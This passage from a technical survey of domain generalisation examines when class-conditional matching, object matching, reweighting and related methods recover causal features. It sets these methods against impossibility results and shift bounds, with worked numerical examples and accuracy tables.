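where D is the domain and H is the entropy. Someone who already knows X_c learns nothing more about the domain from Z, so Z cannot carry a domain-specific quantity such as α.

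Within each class, matching makes Z independent of the domain, and the assumption makes X_c independent of the domain. The proof combines these two facts to conclude that Z is independent of the domain given both Y and X_c, then drops Y because X_c determines it. Combining them is valid only if the data contain no accidental independence, which the paper's causal model assumes. A network that can identify the source could create one. For example, if x_c is spread evenly from 0 to 2 for label 1 in both sources, the network could output x_c in one and 2 − x_c in the other. The distributions of Z would match, but Z would depend on the source for a given x_c.

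### The slab experiment

Mahajan and colleagues then tested a case where the causal feature has the same distribution within each class in every domain. Each example has a linear feature and a slab feature. The linear feature is positive for label 1 and negative for label 0, so a single cut-off separates the classes. The slab feature runs from −1 to 1 and is divided into seven slabs with alternating labels. The slab feature predicts the correct label 90% of the time in every domain.

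The linear feature is reliable only in the sources. Random values near zero replace it in none of the source 1 examples, 10% of the source 2 examples and all of the target examples. A predictor that used only the linear feature could therefore score 100% in source 1 and 95% in source 2, but no better than guessing in the target. One that used only the slabs could score 90% in all three domains.

The table gives accuracy in per cent, averaged over ten runs with 1,000 training examples per source. The last method matches examples that lie in the same slab but come from different sources, which requires knowing each example's slab.

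| Method | Source 1 | Source 2 | Target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 100.0 | 96.0 | 57.6 |
| DANN | 99.9 | 94.8 | 53.0 |
| MMD | 99.9 | 95.9 | 62.9 |
| CORAL | 99.9 | 96.0 | 63.1 |
| C-DANN | 99.9 | 96.0 | 55.9 |
| Conditional MMD | 99.9 | 96.0 | 58.9 |
| Conditional CORAL | 99.9 | 96.0 | 64.7 |
| Random pairs from the same class | 100.0 | 96.1 | 59.5 |
| Pairs from the same slab | 99.9 | 97.8 | 77.8 |

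The conditional methods scored between 55.9% and 64.7% in the target domain, about the same as ordinary training. Mahajan and colleagues conjecture that the network learns the linear feature first because it is simpler, then keeps it because a small shift in its values makes the class distributions match.

If Z uses only the linear feature, it can match the sources only approximately. In source 2, both classes contain the same random values near zero, while source 1 has no such values. A function of the linear feature that matched the sources exactly would have to give both classes the same distribution, so it could not distinguish them. The hyperparameter search also chose the weakest available penalty for all three conditional methods. The experiment is therefore better evidence about matching as developers apply it than about exact matching.

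Matching by slab did not remove the linear feature either. It reached 99.9% accuracy in source 1, well above the 90% possible using the slabs alone.

### The right condition depends on the causal structure

The matching condition is correct for some tasks and wrong for others. Wang and Veitch (2022), in *The Causal Structure of Domain Invariant Supervised Representation Learning*, consider nuisance factors, such as the lighting in a photograph, that affect the input without causing the label. A hidden common cause, whose distribution varies between domains, links these factors to the label. The ideal representation would stay the same if someone changed only the nuisance factors. Wang and Veitch prove that only three families of causal structure fit this setup, and that each implies a different condition on the ideal representation.

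| Structure | Example | Same in every domain |
|---|---|---|
| Anticausal: the label causes the relevant features | Detecting eye disease in a photograph of the retina | P(Z\|Y) |
| Confounded outcome: the hidden cause affects the label and the nuisance factors, but not the relevant features | Predicting whether readers will find a product review helpful | P(Z) |
| Confounded descendant: the relevant features are causes of the label, and other inputs may be its effects | Predicting a disease from a wide range of medical tests | P(Y\|Z) |

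In the eye clinic example, the disease damages blood vessels in the same way everywhere, but the lighting in images of patients with the disease varies between clinics. Class-conditional matching therefore keeps the vessel features and removes brightness. Suppose instead that the task is to predict lung cancer from a patient's history, and smoking raises the risk equally in every hospital. A hospital with more smokers also has a higher share of smokers among its cancer patients, so matching removes smoking from the features even though it causes the disease.

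Wang and Veitch warn that imposing the wrong condition can even increase a model's dependence on nuisance factors, as in the counterexample with x_1, where matching rules out x_c but permits x_c + α. Every representation that ignores the nuisance factors satisfies the right condition, but so do some that depend on them. Even the ideal representation doesn't always allow a single predictor that is optimal in every domain. In the anticausal case, the class frequencies can still change, and in the confounded-outcome case, the relation between the features and the label can differ arbitrarily between domains.

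In *Modeling the Data-Generating Process is Necessary for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, Kaur, Kıcıman and Sharma (2022) reach a similar conclusion for attributes that developers can record, such as lighting or colour. They assume that P(Y|X_c) is stable and distinguish four ways an attribute A can relate to the label.

- A is independent of the label. X_c is then independent of A, both overall and within each class.
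- The label causes A. X_c is independent of A within each class.
- A hidden common cause affects both. X_c is independent of A overall, but not necessarily within each class.
- The way people selected the data links A to the label. X_c is independent of A within each class.

No single independence condition holds in all four cases, so any algorithm that always enforces the same one will fail on some dataset. If P(X_c) also varies between domains, these conditions remain valid only within each domain. For example, when the label causes the lighting, developers should compare images of the same class and domain under different lighting, so that differences between domains in the mix of objects don't affect the comparison.

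Kaur and colleagues tested this on small NORB, a collection of photographs of toys, with lighting that depended on the type of toy. The domains contained different toys, so P(X_c) varied. Requiring features to be independent of lighting gave 72.7% accuracy in the target domain. Requiring independence within each class gave 79.7%, and requiring it within each class and domain gave 85.4%. On coloured digits, where every domain had the same mix of digits, the last two requirements gave almost the same accuracy, at 69.7% and 70.4%.

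All of these conditions scored higher on small NORB than ordinary training (65.5%) and conditional MMD applied to domains (65.8%), so knowing the lighting of each image helped even with the wrong condition. But the wrong conditions were more fragile, and accuracy fell below 40% when the penalty was strong. Kaur and colleagues also chose the settings using data from the target distribution, which a developer working on domain generalisation would not have.

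Their method, CACM, chooses the penalty after a user states how each attribute relates to the label. The user can check from data whether an attribute is correlated with the label. But if P(X_c) varies between domains, the user cannot tell from data alone whether the correlation is an effect of the label or comes from a hidden common cause or a selection effect, and has to know this already. CACM also cannot remove the influence of unrecorded attributes.

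### Matching inputs that show the same object

The remedy that Mahajan and colleagues propose is to compare objects instead of classes. An object is a set of inputs with the same causal features, such as photographs of one person from several angles. Their penalty adds up the distances between representations of the same object in different domains:

Σ dist( φ(x_j), φ(x_k) )

where the sum runs over pairs x_j and x_k that show the same object in two domains. The causal features satisfy this condition however common each object is, so a change in P(X_c) no longer matters. In the counterexample, an object with x_c = 1.5 has x_1 = 2.5 in the first source and 3.5 in the second. The penalty therefore rules out x_1, while x_1 − x_2 gives 1.5 both times.

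Mahajan and colleagues prove that, with unlimited data and a suitable penalty weight, this objective yields the best predictor based on X_c. The theorem requires some randomness in how a domain alters an object. If every image in a domain has the same rotation, a network can memorise how to undo the rotations in the sources and still fail at a new angle. The theorem therefore does not cover the paper's own counterexample, where α is fixed in each domain. A network could learn to subtract 1 in the first source and 2 in the second without learning to subtract x_2 in general. Mahajan and colleagues conjecture that limits on model size discourage such solutions, especially with many domains.

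The method needs to know which inputs show the same object. Data augmentation can supply this information, because an image and its altered copy share their causal features if the alteration leaves those features alone. Wang and Veitch show that requiring the same representation for all altered copies of an image gives the ideal representation under any of their three causal structures. The alterations must cover every possible value of the nuisance factors and leave the relevant features unchanged. Developers can rarely guarantee either condition. For example, changing a bird's colour may make it look like a different species.

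Where no pairs are available, Mahajan and colleagues' MatchDG algorithm tries to find them:

1. Pair each input with a random input of the same class from another domain.
2. Train a representation that brings the pairs together and pushes different classes apart.
3. Replace each partner with the nearest input of the same class in that representation, and repeat.
4. Train a classifier with the object penalty on the final pairs.

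MatchDG assumes that two inputs of the same class have more similar causal features than two inputs of different classes. The counterexample violates this assumption because, in the source domains, an example with x_c just above 0 is closer to one just below 0 than to one with x_c = 3. On rotated digits, with training at 30° and 45° and testing at 0° and 90°, ordinary training scored 59.7%, matching random pairs 63.8%, MatchDG 69.7%, and matching the true pairs 80.4%. About 29% of MatchDG's matches across the training domains were correct.

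Results on chest X-rays were mixed. The researchers shifted every training image without pneumonia downwards to create a misleading clue, and left the target images in place. With the RSNA collection as the target, accuracy was 55.1% for ordinary training, 58.2% for MatchDG and 64.3% when MatchDG also used altered copies of images. Training on RSNA itself gave 73.8%. With the CheXpert collection as the target, ordinary training reached 60.9%, and neither version of MatchDG did better.

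### Reweighting the causal features

A second remedy keeps the comparison between domains but corrects for differences in P(X_c). *Weighted Risk Invariance* (Wong, Gleason and colleagues, 2024) applies it to methods such as VREx, which penalise differences in average loss between sources to find invariant features. These methods have a similar weakness to class-conditional matching.

Suppose that in every domain the rule Y = X_c is wrong for 10% of examples with X_c = 1 and 30% of examples with X_c = 0. Its error rate is 20% in a source where half of the examples have X_c = 1, and 14% in a source where 80% do. A method that penalizes unequal losses would penalize this rule even though it uses only the causal feature.

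Wong and colleagues instead weight each example in source i by the probability of its causal features in source j, and the reverse:

E_i[ p_j(X_c) L(Y, f(X)) ] = E_j[ p_i(X_c) L(Y, f(X)) ]

In the example, the left side is 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.07. The right side has the same factors in a different order, so it is also 0.07. The two sides agree for every predictor that uses only X_c, provided P(Y|X_c) is stable. The same weights would make P(X_c|Y) match across the sources, because they give X_c the same distribution in both.

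For linear models, Wong and colleagues prove that a predictor satisfying this condition ignores the non-causal features if there are more sources than non-causal features and the sources differ enough. However, the weights depend on the distribution of X_c, which the method is meant to find. Their algorithm alternates between fitting the predictor and estimating the distributions from its features, with no guarantee of convergence. The sources must also overlap, because if the estimated distributions have no values in common, every weight is zero and any predictor satisfies the condition.

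On coloured digits with more label errors for some digits than for others, the method scored 75.1% when the sources had the same mix of digits and 74.7% when the mix differed. IRM fell from 67.2% to 61.3% and VREx from 67.4% to 58.2%. The advantage was much smaller on five collections of real images, where the method averaged 62.5% and ordinary training 62.0%. All of these tests used target data to choose the settings.

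### Choosing a condition without knowing the structure

The sources give some evidence of which condition is right. In the two-source coin example at the start of this section, P(Y|X_c) is the same in both sources but P(X_c|Y) is not, which suggests matching P(Y|Z). If X_c had the same distribution in both sources, all the conditions would hold and the data could not be used to choose between them.

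Behnam and Wang (2026), in *Structure-agnostic Causal Representation Learning*, automate this choice among the three conditions of Wang and Veitch with a method called SaCRL. It measures how strongly the current representation violates each condition and gives most weight to the condition with the smallest violation. A prediction loss discourages trivial solutions such as a constant representation. SaCRL identified the correct structure in at least 95% of runs with 5,000 simulated examples, and in 75% to 95% of runs on data simulated from published causal networks. The theory requires the sources to vary in P(X), P(X|Y) and P(Y|X), so that the data can distinguish the structures.

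Results on real images were less clear. On PACS, which contains photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches, SaCRL selected class-conditional matching for two of the four combinations of source domains and matching of P(Y|Z) for the other two. A statistical test rejected an exact fit every time. With a fixed, pretrained network supplying the features, SaCRL averaged 64.3%, compared with 62.2% for ordinary training. With the whole network trained and photographs as the target, SaCRL scored 95.0% and ordinary training scored 95.1%. The researchers chose the penalty weight using target accuracy.

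On coloured digits, SaCRL selected class-conditional matching in 92% of runs and scored 45.2%, ahead of 27.2% for ordinary training. But guessing between the two classes would score about 50%, and CIRCE, a method that always enforces class-conditional matching, scored 10.3%. Selecting the right condition therefore did not ensure that training found the right features.

Other work also treats the causal structure as uncertain. *Abduction-Deduction Entanglement* (2026) attributes the lack of consistent gains over ordinary training partly to methods assuming structures that differ from those of real tasks. *How Useful is Causal Invariance for Domain Adaptation in Finite-Sample Settings?* (2026) starts from a list of feature sets that might be invariant, since causal knowledge rarely identifies a single one. It examines when such a list, combined with limited source and target data, lets a learner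 reduce its excess risk faster than any learner without the list.

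## When generalisation to unseen domains is achievable

Without target data, a developer has to assume something about how the target resembles the sources. How much they must assume depends on whether the predictor has to be optimal in every target or only good enough.

### Optimal everywhere or acceptable everywhere

The stricter goal is a single predictor that is optimal in every domain of a family, seen or unseen. *Why Domain Generalization Fail?* writes the set of such predictors as

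F* = ∩_d argmin_f R_d(f)

A predictor belongs to F* only if no other predictor has a lower expected loss in any domain d.

The weaker goal is a single classifier whose error rate stays below a threshold in every domain. *How Many Domains Suffice for Domain Generalization?* (Dwork, Hu and Shao, 2025) uses 30% as an example threshold and assumes only that such a classifier exists. The classifier need not be the best one in any domain.

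Suppose the two clinics with different cut-offs for high blood pressure have the same mix of patients, and 20% have readings from 130 to 139, which only one clinic labels as high. Each clinic has a perfect rule, but no rule is perfect in both, so F* is empty. Any single rule mislabels each of those readings in one clinic or the other, so its two error rates add up to at least 20%. A cut-off that divides the group in half is wrong for 10% of patients in each clinic. If a 10% error rate is acceptable, the clinics can share that rule.

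Sometimes even the weaker goal cannot be achieved. In the coin example, predicting Y = X_c is wrong 10% of the time in a domain with the 0.9 and 0.1 mechanism and 70% of the time in one with the 0.3 and 0.7 mechanism. The opposite rule is wrong 90% and 30% of the time. No rule based on X_c, even a randomised one, has a worst-case error rate below the 50% that guessing gives.

### Covariate shift is not enough

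The classic bound for domain adaptation adds two terms to the source error: the distance between the input distributions, and β, the lowest combined error of a single classifier on both domains. *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* (Ben-David et al., 2010) proves that, under covariate shift, neither a small distance nor a small β is enough on its own to guarantee success. This holds for any algorithm without target labels, even if it has unlabelled target data, so it also applies to domain generalisation.

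A small distance between domains is not enough, as a simple example shows. Let the inputs be the whole numbers from 1 to 1,000, and let each classifier predict 1 above some cut-off and 0 below it. The source contains the even numbers, all with label 0, and the target contains the odd numbers. Any range of numbers includes almost equal shares of the two domains, so cut-off rules can hardly tell them apart and the distance is close to 0. The odd numbers might all have label 0 or all have label 1. Covariate shift holds and the learner has the same data in both cases. Any predictor's target error rates in the two cases add up to 100%, so its error rate is at least 50% in one of them. If the target labels are all 1, β is 1, which explains the failure, but the learner cannot know this.

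Suppose the source contains only adults and the target only children. Two classifiers agree on every adult and disagree on every child. β is 0 because one classifier is correct for everyone, but the source labels don't show which one, and the distance between the domains is large.

A label-mechanism shift violates the covariate-shift assumption and raises β. In the coin example, the distance is 0 because heads and tails are equally common in both domains. If both domains have the 0.9 and 0.1 mechanism, β is 0.2, entirely from label noise. If the target has the 0.3 and 0.7 mechanism instead, β rises to 0.8. The bound on the source rule's target error is then 0.1 + 0 + 0.8 = 90%, while its actual target error is 70%. Without target labels, a developer could not tell that β had risen.

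### A bad target made by relabelling unseen inputs

Ruan, Dubois and Maddison (2022), in *Optimal Representations for Covariate Shift*, studied an ideal learner with unlimited source data. The learner picks any predictor from Z with the lowest source loss, and the representation's score is the target loss of the worst such choice. They assume that the best prediction for an input is the same in every domain that contains it, and that every domain calls for the same set of predictions. Under these assumptions a representation is optimal if and only if it meets two conditions:

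1. Some predictor from Z has the lowest possible loss averaged over all domains.
2. The same values of Z occur in every domain.

The second condition depends only on which values occur, so it is weaker than marginal or class-conditional matching, which also constrain how often they occur. For example, if heads make up 50% of examples in one source and 80% in another, X_c satisfies this condition but fails class-conditional matching. With the right-or-wrong loss, the theory also allows the label mechanism to change as long as the most probable label for each input stays the same.

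Checking these conditions requires knowledge of the target domain. Ruan and colleagues prove that source data cannot replace this knowledge by constructing, for any representation a learner might choose, a target domain on which that representation performs poorly.

1. Find the best constant prediction for the source, say "healthy".
2. Find an image that never occurs in the source and that the source-fitted model labels "pneumonia".
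3. Create a target in which 90% of patients have this image and are healthy, and the other 10% follow the source distribution.

The model is wrong for at least 90% of the target's patients, while predicting "healthy" for everyone is wrong for at most 10%. The target satisfies the theory's assumptions because they don't constrain the label of an image that the source doesn't contain. Such an image must exist if the model beats the constant prediction in any target outside the source, so whenever the model succeeds in this way, there are also infinitely many possible targets where it fails. If the representation also gives the new image a value of Z that never occurred in the source, the worst source-fitted predictor can have a target error arbitrarily close to 100%.

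This rules out a guarantee over all targets, but it is weak evidence about typical ones, since few hospitals would see the same unfamiliar image in 90% of their patients. Ruan and colleagues suggest that the result may explain why domain generalisation methods struggled to beat ordinary training. That explanation is plausible, but it does not follow from the theorem.

Ruan and colleagues also propose using pairs of images and captions to supply the missing knowledge. A sketch of a dog and a photograph of a dog tend to have similar captions, so a representation that predicts the caption keeps information about the animal and drops much of the style. CLIP, a model trained on 400 million such pairs, already works roughly this way. By adjusting its representations, they achieved the best results at the time on DomainBed, the standard collection of domain generalisation tests.

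### No free lunch even with perfect labels

*Hierarchical Domain Generalization* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) proves a theorem with a similar conclusion for a setting without label noise or sampling error. It assumes that one fixed rule labels an infinite set of inputs. The learner knows a class of candidate rules, sees every label in a finite training region, and must find the rule that is correct for all inputs.

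Suppose there are three candidate rules for labelling whole numbers: only even numbers get label 1, every number gets 1, or every number gets 0. If the training region is the first million even numbers and all their labels are 1, the first two rules fit equally well. A million more even numbers would not distinguish between them, but a single labelled odd number would.

The general proof uses the same idea. With three rules and two possible labels, at least two of the rules agree on any given input. Since there are infinitely many inputs, some pair of rules must agree on infinitely many of them. An adversary can choose a training region of any size from those inputs, and the training data will not distinguish the two rules. So for any class of more than two rules and any training size, some training region makes every learner fail.

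The problem remains even if we tolerate some errors. Suppose the learner trains on even numbers, and odd numbers make up half of the test. The two rules that fit the training data disagree on every odd number, so any predictor has an error rate of at least 25% under one of them. Yang and colleagues prove that if an adversary chooses the training region, then for every class of more than two rules there is some level that no amount of training data can guarantee an error rate below.

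If the class is finite and the training distribution covers every input, meaning each has some chance of appearing, a large enough sample works for any test distribution. Alternatively, the developer can fix in advance the order in which inputs become available. Earlier work used this approach to identify finite automata, which are simple machines that read a string of symbols and accept or reject it. If an automaton has at most q states, the labels of all strings up to length 2q − 2 determine its answers for every longer string. This guarantee depends on ordering the strings by length, and another order could require far more data.

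This theory assumes that the labelling rule is the same in every domain, so these failures can occur without a label-mechanism shift. If the rule did shift, even knowing the source label of every possible input would not determine the target labels.

### Necessary and sufficient conditions for optimality

*Why Domain Generalization Fail?* assumes that every value of the causal features found in any domain also occurs in at least one source domain, though its frequency may differ. This is the coverage that the negative results show to be missing. The paper cites a 2021 result by Ahuja and colleagues that generalisation is impossible without such overlap, even in a simple linear setting.

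Suppose a disease depends on two blood measurements that are always equal in the source hospitals. The rules "ill if the first measurement is above zero" and "ill if the second is above zero" then fit the source data equally well, but they give opposite predictions for a target patient with one measurement above zero and one below. Both rules are linear and use only causal features, so restricting the model to linear rules or causal features doesn't help choose between them.

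The theory also assumes that two values of X_c have the same label probabilities if they can produce the same input. A blurred image that could show a cow or a dog violates this assumption. If both assumptions hold and the label mechanism is stable, the following conditions apply.

| Condition | Role |
|---|---|
| The predictor is optimal in every source | Necessary |
| Z keeps all the information in the input about the invariant features | Necessary |
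| The predictor is optimal in every source, and Z is an invariant representation that depends only on the causal features | Sufficient |
| The predictor is optimal in every source, and the sources cover every combination of causal and non-causal features | Sufficient |
| The predictor is optimal in every source and on every altered copy of the sources that preserves the causal features | Sufficient |

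The second condition, that Z keeps this information, is necessary and sufficient for some classifier on top of Z to be optimal in every domain.

Developers can use the first condition to detect failure. For example, if label 1 has probability 0.9 in one hospital and 0.6 in another after a coin lands heads, no predictor based on X_c can have the lowest possible log loss in both, so none can be optimal in every domain. Even if the condition holds across the source domains, it may not hold in the target. According to the paper, developers cannot verify the sufficient conditions with only a few domains.

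Class-conditional matching is meant to produce an invariant representation. But when heads are more common in one source than in another, exact matching discards X_c, which violates the second necessary condition.

The paper's method, subspace representation alignment (SRA), groups examples by their predicted class probabilities and matches features across domains within each group. If the predictions are optimal, examples in the same group have the same label probabilities in every source, so matching them does not conflict with prediction. In the coin example, heads form one group and tails another. X_c is constant within each group, so SRA can keep it.

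On five image collections, SRA averaged 64.6% accuracy, compared with 62.0% for C-DANN and 62.6% for DANN. But on VLCS, which contains photographs from four datasets, SRA scored 76.4% and C-DANN scored 77.5%. Combining SRA with SWAD, which averages a network's weights over the course of training, raised the average to 67.9%, compared with 66.9% for SWAD alone.

A separate test on the PACS images examined the effect of discarding information. It added a penalty on the amount of information in Z, and raising the penalty's weight from 1 to 100 reduced average accuracy from 88.1% to 75.8%. Almost all of the loss came from cartoons and sketches, and accuracy on sketches fell from 82.6% to 44.1%. This fits the theory, although such a strong penalty could also have impaired training in other ways.

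If the label mechanism changes, the sufficient conditions are no longer sufficient, as the coin example showed.

### How many domains are enough

The weaker goal allows a guarantee without a causal model. Dwork and colleagues treat domains much as ordinary learning theory treats examples. A developer draws n domains at random from a population, such as all the hospitals in a country, and aims for a classifier with an error rate of at most τ in almost all domains in that population.

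The number of domains needed depends on how independently a classifier can succeed in some domains and fail in others. A class of classifiers shatters a set of domains, at threshold τ and with margin α, if for every way of dividing the set into two groups, the class contains a classifier with an error rate below τ − α in every domain of the first group and above τ in every domain of the second. The domain shattering dimension is the size of the largest set that the class shatters.

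For example, let τ be 30% and α be 10%, so a classifier succeeds if its error rate is below 20% and fails if it is above 30%. Three hospitals use different scanners, and four classifiers have the following error rates.

| Classifier | Hospital A | Hospital B | Hospital C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% | 15% |
| 2 | 10% | 40% | 15% |
| 3 | 40% | 10% | 15% |
| 4 | 40% | 40% | 15% |

The classifiers show all four combinations of success and failure in A and B, so they shatter that pair. No set containing C can be shattered because every classifier succeeds in C. The dimension is therefore 2, and success in A gives no information about success in B. With only classifiers 1 and 4, the dimension would be 1, since any classifier that succeeds in A also succeeds in B.

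The learning method is to choose the classifier whose worst error rate across the sources is lowest. Suppose the developer can estimate each error rate to within ε, and some classifier has an error rate of at most τ − α − 2ε in every domain. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ, the share of the population in which the chosen classifier has an error rate above τ is at most

C · (k log² n + log(1/δ)) / n

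where k is the domain shattering dimension and C is a constant. The chosen classifier succeeds in every sampled domain, because the best one does. A classifier that fails in 10% of the population would succeed in 50 randomly chosen domains with probability 0.9^50, or about 0.5%. The dimension limits how many different patterns of success and failure the class can produce, and so the chance that one of them looks good by luck.

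Ordinary training can fail to generalise to unseen domains because it minimises the average error. Dwork and colleagues compare a classifier with a 30% error rate in every domain to one with no errors in half of the domains and a 50% error rate in the rest. Ordinary training selects the second because its average error is 25%, although it is no better than guessing in half of the domains.

They also prove a lower bound that matches the upper one except for logarithmic factors, but it uses a slightly stricter threshold and may require adding a few domains to the family. The hospital example shows why extra domains may be needed. Classifier 1 is at least as good as the others everywhere, so a developer who knew the family could choose it without collecting any data. The proof therefore adds domains that mix an easy task with a label-reversed copy of a hospital. In the copy of hospital A, classifier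 1 has an error rate of about 26% and classifier 3 about 17%. At the stricter threshold, about 22% here, classifier 1 passes in A but fails in the copy, so the developer needs data to know which of the two is in the population.

The VC dimension V of a class is the largest number of inputs that the class can label in every possible way. For any fixed margin α, the domain shattering dimension is at most a constant times V log(1/α). A class that is learnable in a single domain has a finite V, so it is also learnable across domains in this sense. The bound grows as the margin shrinks, and some classes reach it up to a constant factor, so the domain shattering dimension can be far larger than V. It can also be far smaller if the domains are alike, and it is at most 1 if each classifier has nearly the same error rate in all of them.

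A label-mechanism shift limits how good the best single classifier can be. For the two clinics, the lowest worst-case error rate is 10%, and data from more clinics cannot reduce it. For the coin domains with opposite mechanisms, it is 50%, so the theorem gives no useful guarantee. The same is true even if the reversed mechanism occurs in only 1% of hospitals, because the theorem requires one classifier to be good in every domain. A rule that works in the other 99% may still be good enough in practice, but it does not meet this requirement.

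The guarantee also applies only to targets from the same population as the sources. If the sources are American hospitals, for example, it does not cover a hospital in another country with its own diagnostic guidelines.

### How many examples per domain

The min-max method has to estimate every classifier's error rate in each source. By a standard result, a sufficient number of labelled examples per domain is a constant times

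(V + log(n/δ)) / ε²

This number grows slowly with the number of domains n because all the estimates must be accurate at the same time.

Zheng (2026), in *How Many Samples Are Enough for Learning Across Domains?*, proposes a different relation for ordinary training on the pooled sources. With E domains and a target excess loss of ε, the required number of examples per domain is

N ≥ a/(ε²E) + b/ε

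where a and b do not depend on E. More domains would therefore reduce the number of examples needed from each, but never below b/ε.

Zheng's theorem allows each domain to have its own best classifier, but a step in the proof works only if the domains share one. Label-mechanism shift violates this unstated assumption. Two hospitals with identical patients and opposite labels are a counterexample to the theorem. Each has a perfect classifier, but any shared classifier has an average error rate of 50%, however many examples the hospitals supply.

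The formula comes from an upper bound on the loss, so it shows when that bound is small, not when learning is impossible. Even with a shared best classifier, it therefore does not give a true minimum. If the goal is a low average error, one labelled example from each of many randomly chosen domains forms an ordinary training set, so the b/ε minimum does not always apply.

### Measuring covariate and concept shift separately

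Other bounds are meant to measure how much each kind of shift contributes to the target error. Zhao and colleagues proved one in 2019 for tasks where a function f_S labels source inputs and f_T labels target inputs. Their measure of concept shift is the average of |f_S(x) − f_T(x)| over the inputs of one domain. This average has no definite value if the target contains inputs that never occur in the source. For example, if every reading at one clinic is below 120 and every reading at another is above 150, we can't tell from the data how the first clinic would have labelled a reading of 160.

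Chen and Xia (2025), in *General and Estimable Learning Bound Unifying Covariate and Concept Shifts*, avoid this by comparing pairs of nearby inputs. They use optimal transport, which finds the cheapest way to move one distribution onto another, and thereby pairs source inputs with target inputs. A small added term makes the pairing unique. The bound is

R_t(h) ≤ R_s(h) + L_h L′ S_cov + L S_cpt

S_cov is essentially the average distance between the inputs that the transport pairs. S_cpt is the average distance between the label distributions of the paired inputs. L_h limits how fast h's predictions can change with the input, and L′ and L limit how fast the loss can change with the prediction and the label.

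In the coin example, we omit the small added term and use absolute error as the loss, so L is 1. Heads pair with heads and tails with tails, so S_cov is 0. The probability of label 1 differs by 0.6 in both cases, so S_cpt is 0.6. The bound for the source rule is 0.1 + 0 + 0.6 = 0.7, which equals its target error rate.

Matching can reduce S_cov to 0 and still leave S_cpt at 1, its maximum, as in the one-number example where marginal matching reversed the classes. However, S_cpt measures any difference in P(Y|X), so it cannot distinguish a label-mechanism shift from a change in class frequencies that reweighting could correct.

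Chen and Xia's DataShifts algorithm estimates both terms from labelled samples of the two domains. Estimates of the transport cost are usually too high when inputs have many features, since even two samples from the same distribution can be far apart. DataShifts corrects for this by splitting each sample in half and measuring the distance between the halves.

The concept-shift estimate is also biased upward because it compares the labels of individual examples, so it counts label noise as concept shift. If both coin domains have the 0.9 and 0.1 mechanism, S_cpt is 0, but the labels of paired examples differ 18% of the time. With the 0.3 and 0.7 target, the estimate is about 0.66 instead of 0.6. Chen and Xia prove a limit on this bias, and the bias disappears if the input determines the label.

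They tested the bound on data from a competition to predict how mutations affect the heat stability of enzymes. They trained a small network on the largest enzyme family and treated the other 179 families as targets. The test errors were generally just below the estimated bounds. *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts*, a 2026 version of the theory by the same researchers, adds tests on coloured digits and PACS.

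Chen and Xia's estimate needs labelled target data, so the bound cannot provide a guarantee for a domain without labels. They describe their method as predicting errors before deployment, but a developer with labelled target data could measure the target error directly. The bound is more useful for diagnosis, because it shows whether the inputs or the labels account for most of the shift.

### Returning more than one label

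When no single answer is right in every domain, a predictor can return a set of labels and count as correct if the set contains the true one. For the two clinics, it could return "normal" below 130, "high" at 140 or above, and both labels in between. This set never excludes the correct label in either clinic, while the best single-label rule is wrong for 10% of patients. However, 20% of patients get no definite answer, and someone who knows the clinic's cut-off has to decide.

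A rule that always returns every label would also avoid errors, so the objective has to penalise large sets. Suppose a wrong label has a loss of 1 and returning both labels has a loss of c. The set-valued rule has an average loss of 0.2c in each clinic, so it beats the best single-label rule if c is below 0.5. Dwork and colleagues note that their method and proof do not depend on binary labels. With this loss in place of the error rate, the same reasoning can give a guarantee for set-valued predictors across a population of domains.

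Prediction sets are less useful if the label mechanisms differ between domains for most inputs. In the two-hospital example, Y = X_c is wrong 10% of the time in one hospital and 40% in the other. If the set may miss the true label for at most 10% of patients in each hospital, a predictor that cannot tell the hospitals apart can return a single label for only a quarter of patients, since 0.25 × 40% = 10%. With the opposite mechanisms of 0.9 and 0.3 after heads, it would have to return both labels even more often.

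The sources must also give different labels to the inputs for which the predictor should learn to return both. If every source clinic uses a cut-off of 140, the predictor returns only "normal" for a reading of 135, which is wrong in a target clinic that uses 130. If the sources use cut-offs from 130 to 140, the predictor can learn to return both labels in that range, but it will still be wrong about a reading of 125 in a clinic that uses 120.

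## What unlabelled target data can recover after a label-mechanism shift

Unlabelled data from a target hospital gives developers its P(X) but doesn't directly show how the hospital assigns labels. If some input features depend on the label, the data can still contain information about the labelling, and developers can sometimes recover P(Y|X) without any target labels. They need at least one feature that depends on the label in the same way in every domain, because otherwise the same inputs can be consistent with very different labels.

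### Different labels behind the same inputs

Chen and Bühlmann (2020), in *Domain adaptation under structural causal models*, give an example with a numerical label and one input:

Y = N_Y + a_Y

X = 2Y + N_X + a_X

The noise terms N_Y and N_X have mean 0 and variances 1 and 0.1. The shifts a_Y and a_X are constant within a domain but differ between domains. The mean of X is 2a_Y + a_X, so a change in one shift can offset a change in the other.

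| a_X | a_Y | Mean of X | Variance of X | Best prediction of Y when X = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.5 | 3 | 4.1 | 1.5 |
| 1 | 1 | 3 | 4.1 | 1 |
| 3 | 0 | 3 | 4.1 | 0 |

(The paper prints the variance as 1.1, but its equations give 2² × 1 + 0.1 = 4.1.)

All three targets have the same distribution of X, so a learner cannot tell them apart even with unlimited unlabelled data. If it knew the shifts, it could predict Y with a squared error of about 0.02. Without them, its excess squared error is at least 0.56 in either the first or the last target, because the best predictions for those two always differ by 1.5 and any prediction is at least 0.75 away from one of them.

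The label has no causes in this example, so a change in a_Y is the numerical counterpart of label shift. A change in a_Y alone would be easy to correct, but P(X|Y) may have changed too. The same ambiguity arises if Y has causes and a_Y is part of the label mechanism.

### What matching costs when the label moves

Chen and Bühlmann work out the cost of this for linear models in which the label causes all the inputs and domains differ by shifts in the means. They consider a simple form of marginal matching that requires the average prediction to be the same in the source and the target. Its squared error in the target is

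R_t = R_s + (a_Y,s − a_Y,t)²

where R_s is the same predictor's error in the source. The second term is a plain bias. Training makes the average prediction equal the average source label, and matching then forces the same average on the target, where the average label has moved.

Matching can also select an input that predicts poorly in the target. In another of their examples, Y has two effects, X_1 = Y + a_1 + noise and X_2 = −Y + a_2 + noise. The label's own shift, a_1 and a_2 are all 1 in the source and −1 in the target. The mean of X_2 is 0 in both domains because a_2 cancels the label's shift, so matching keeps X_2 and drops X_1. The average prediction then stays at 1 while the average label falls to −1, and the squared error rises from 0.07 in the source to 4.07 in the target. Ordinary training on the source gives a target error of 0.20, and the best linear predictor for the target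 has an error of 0.04.

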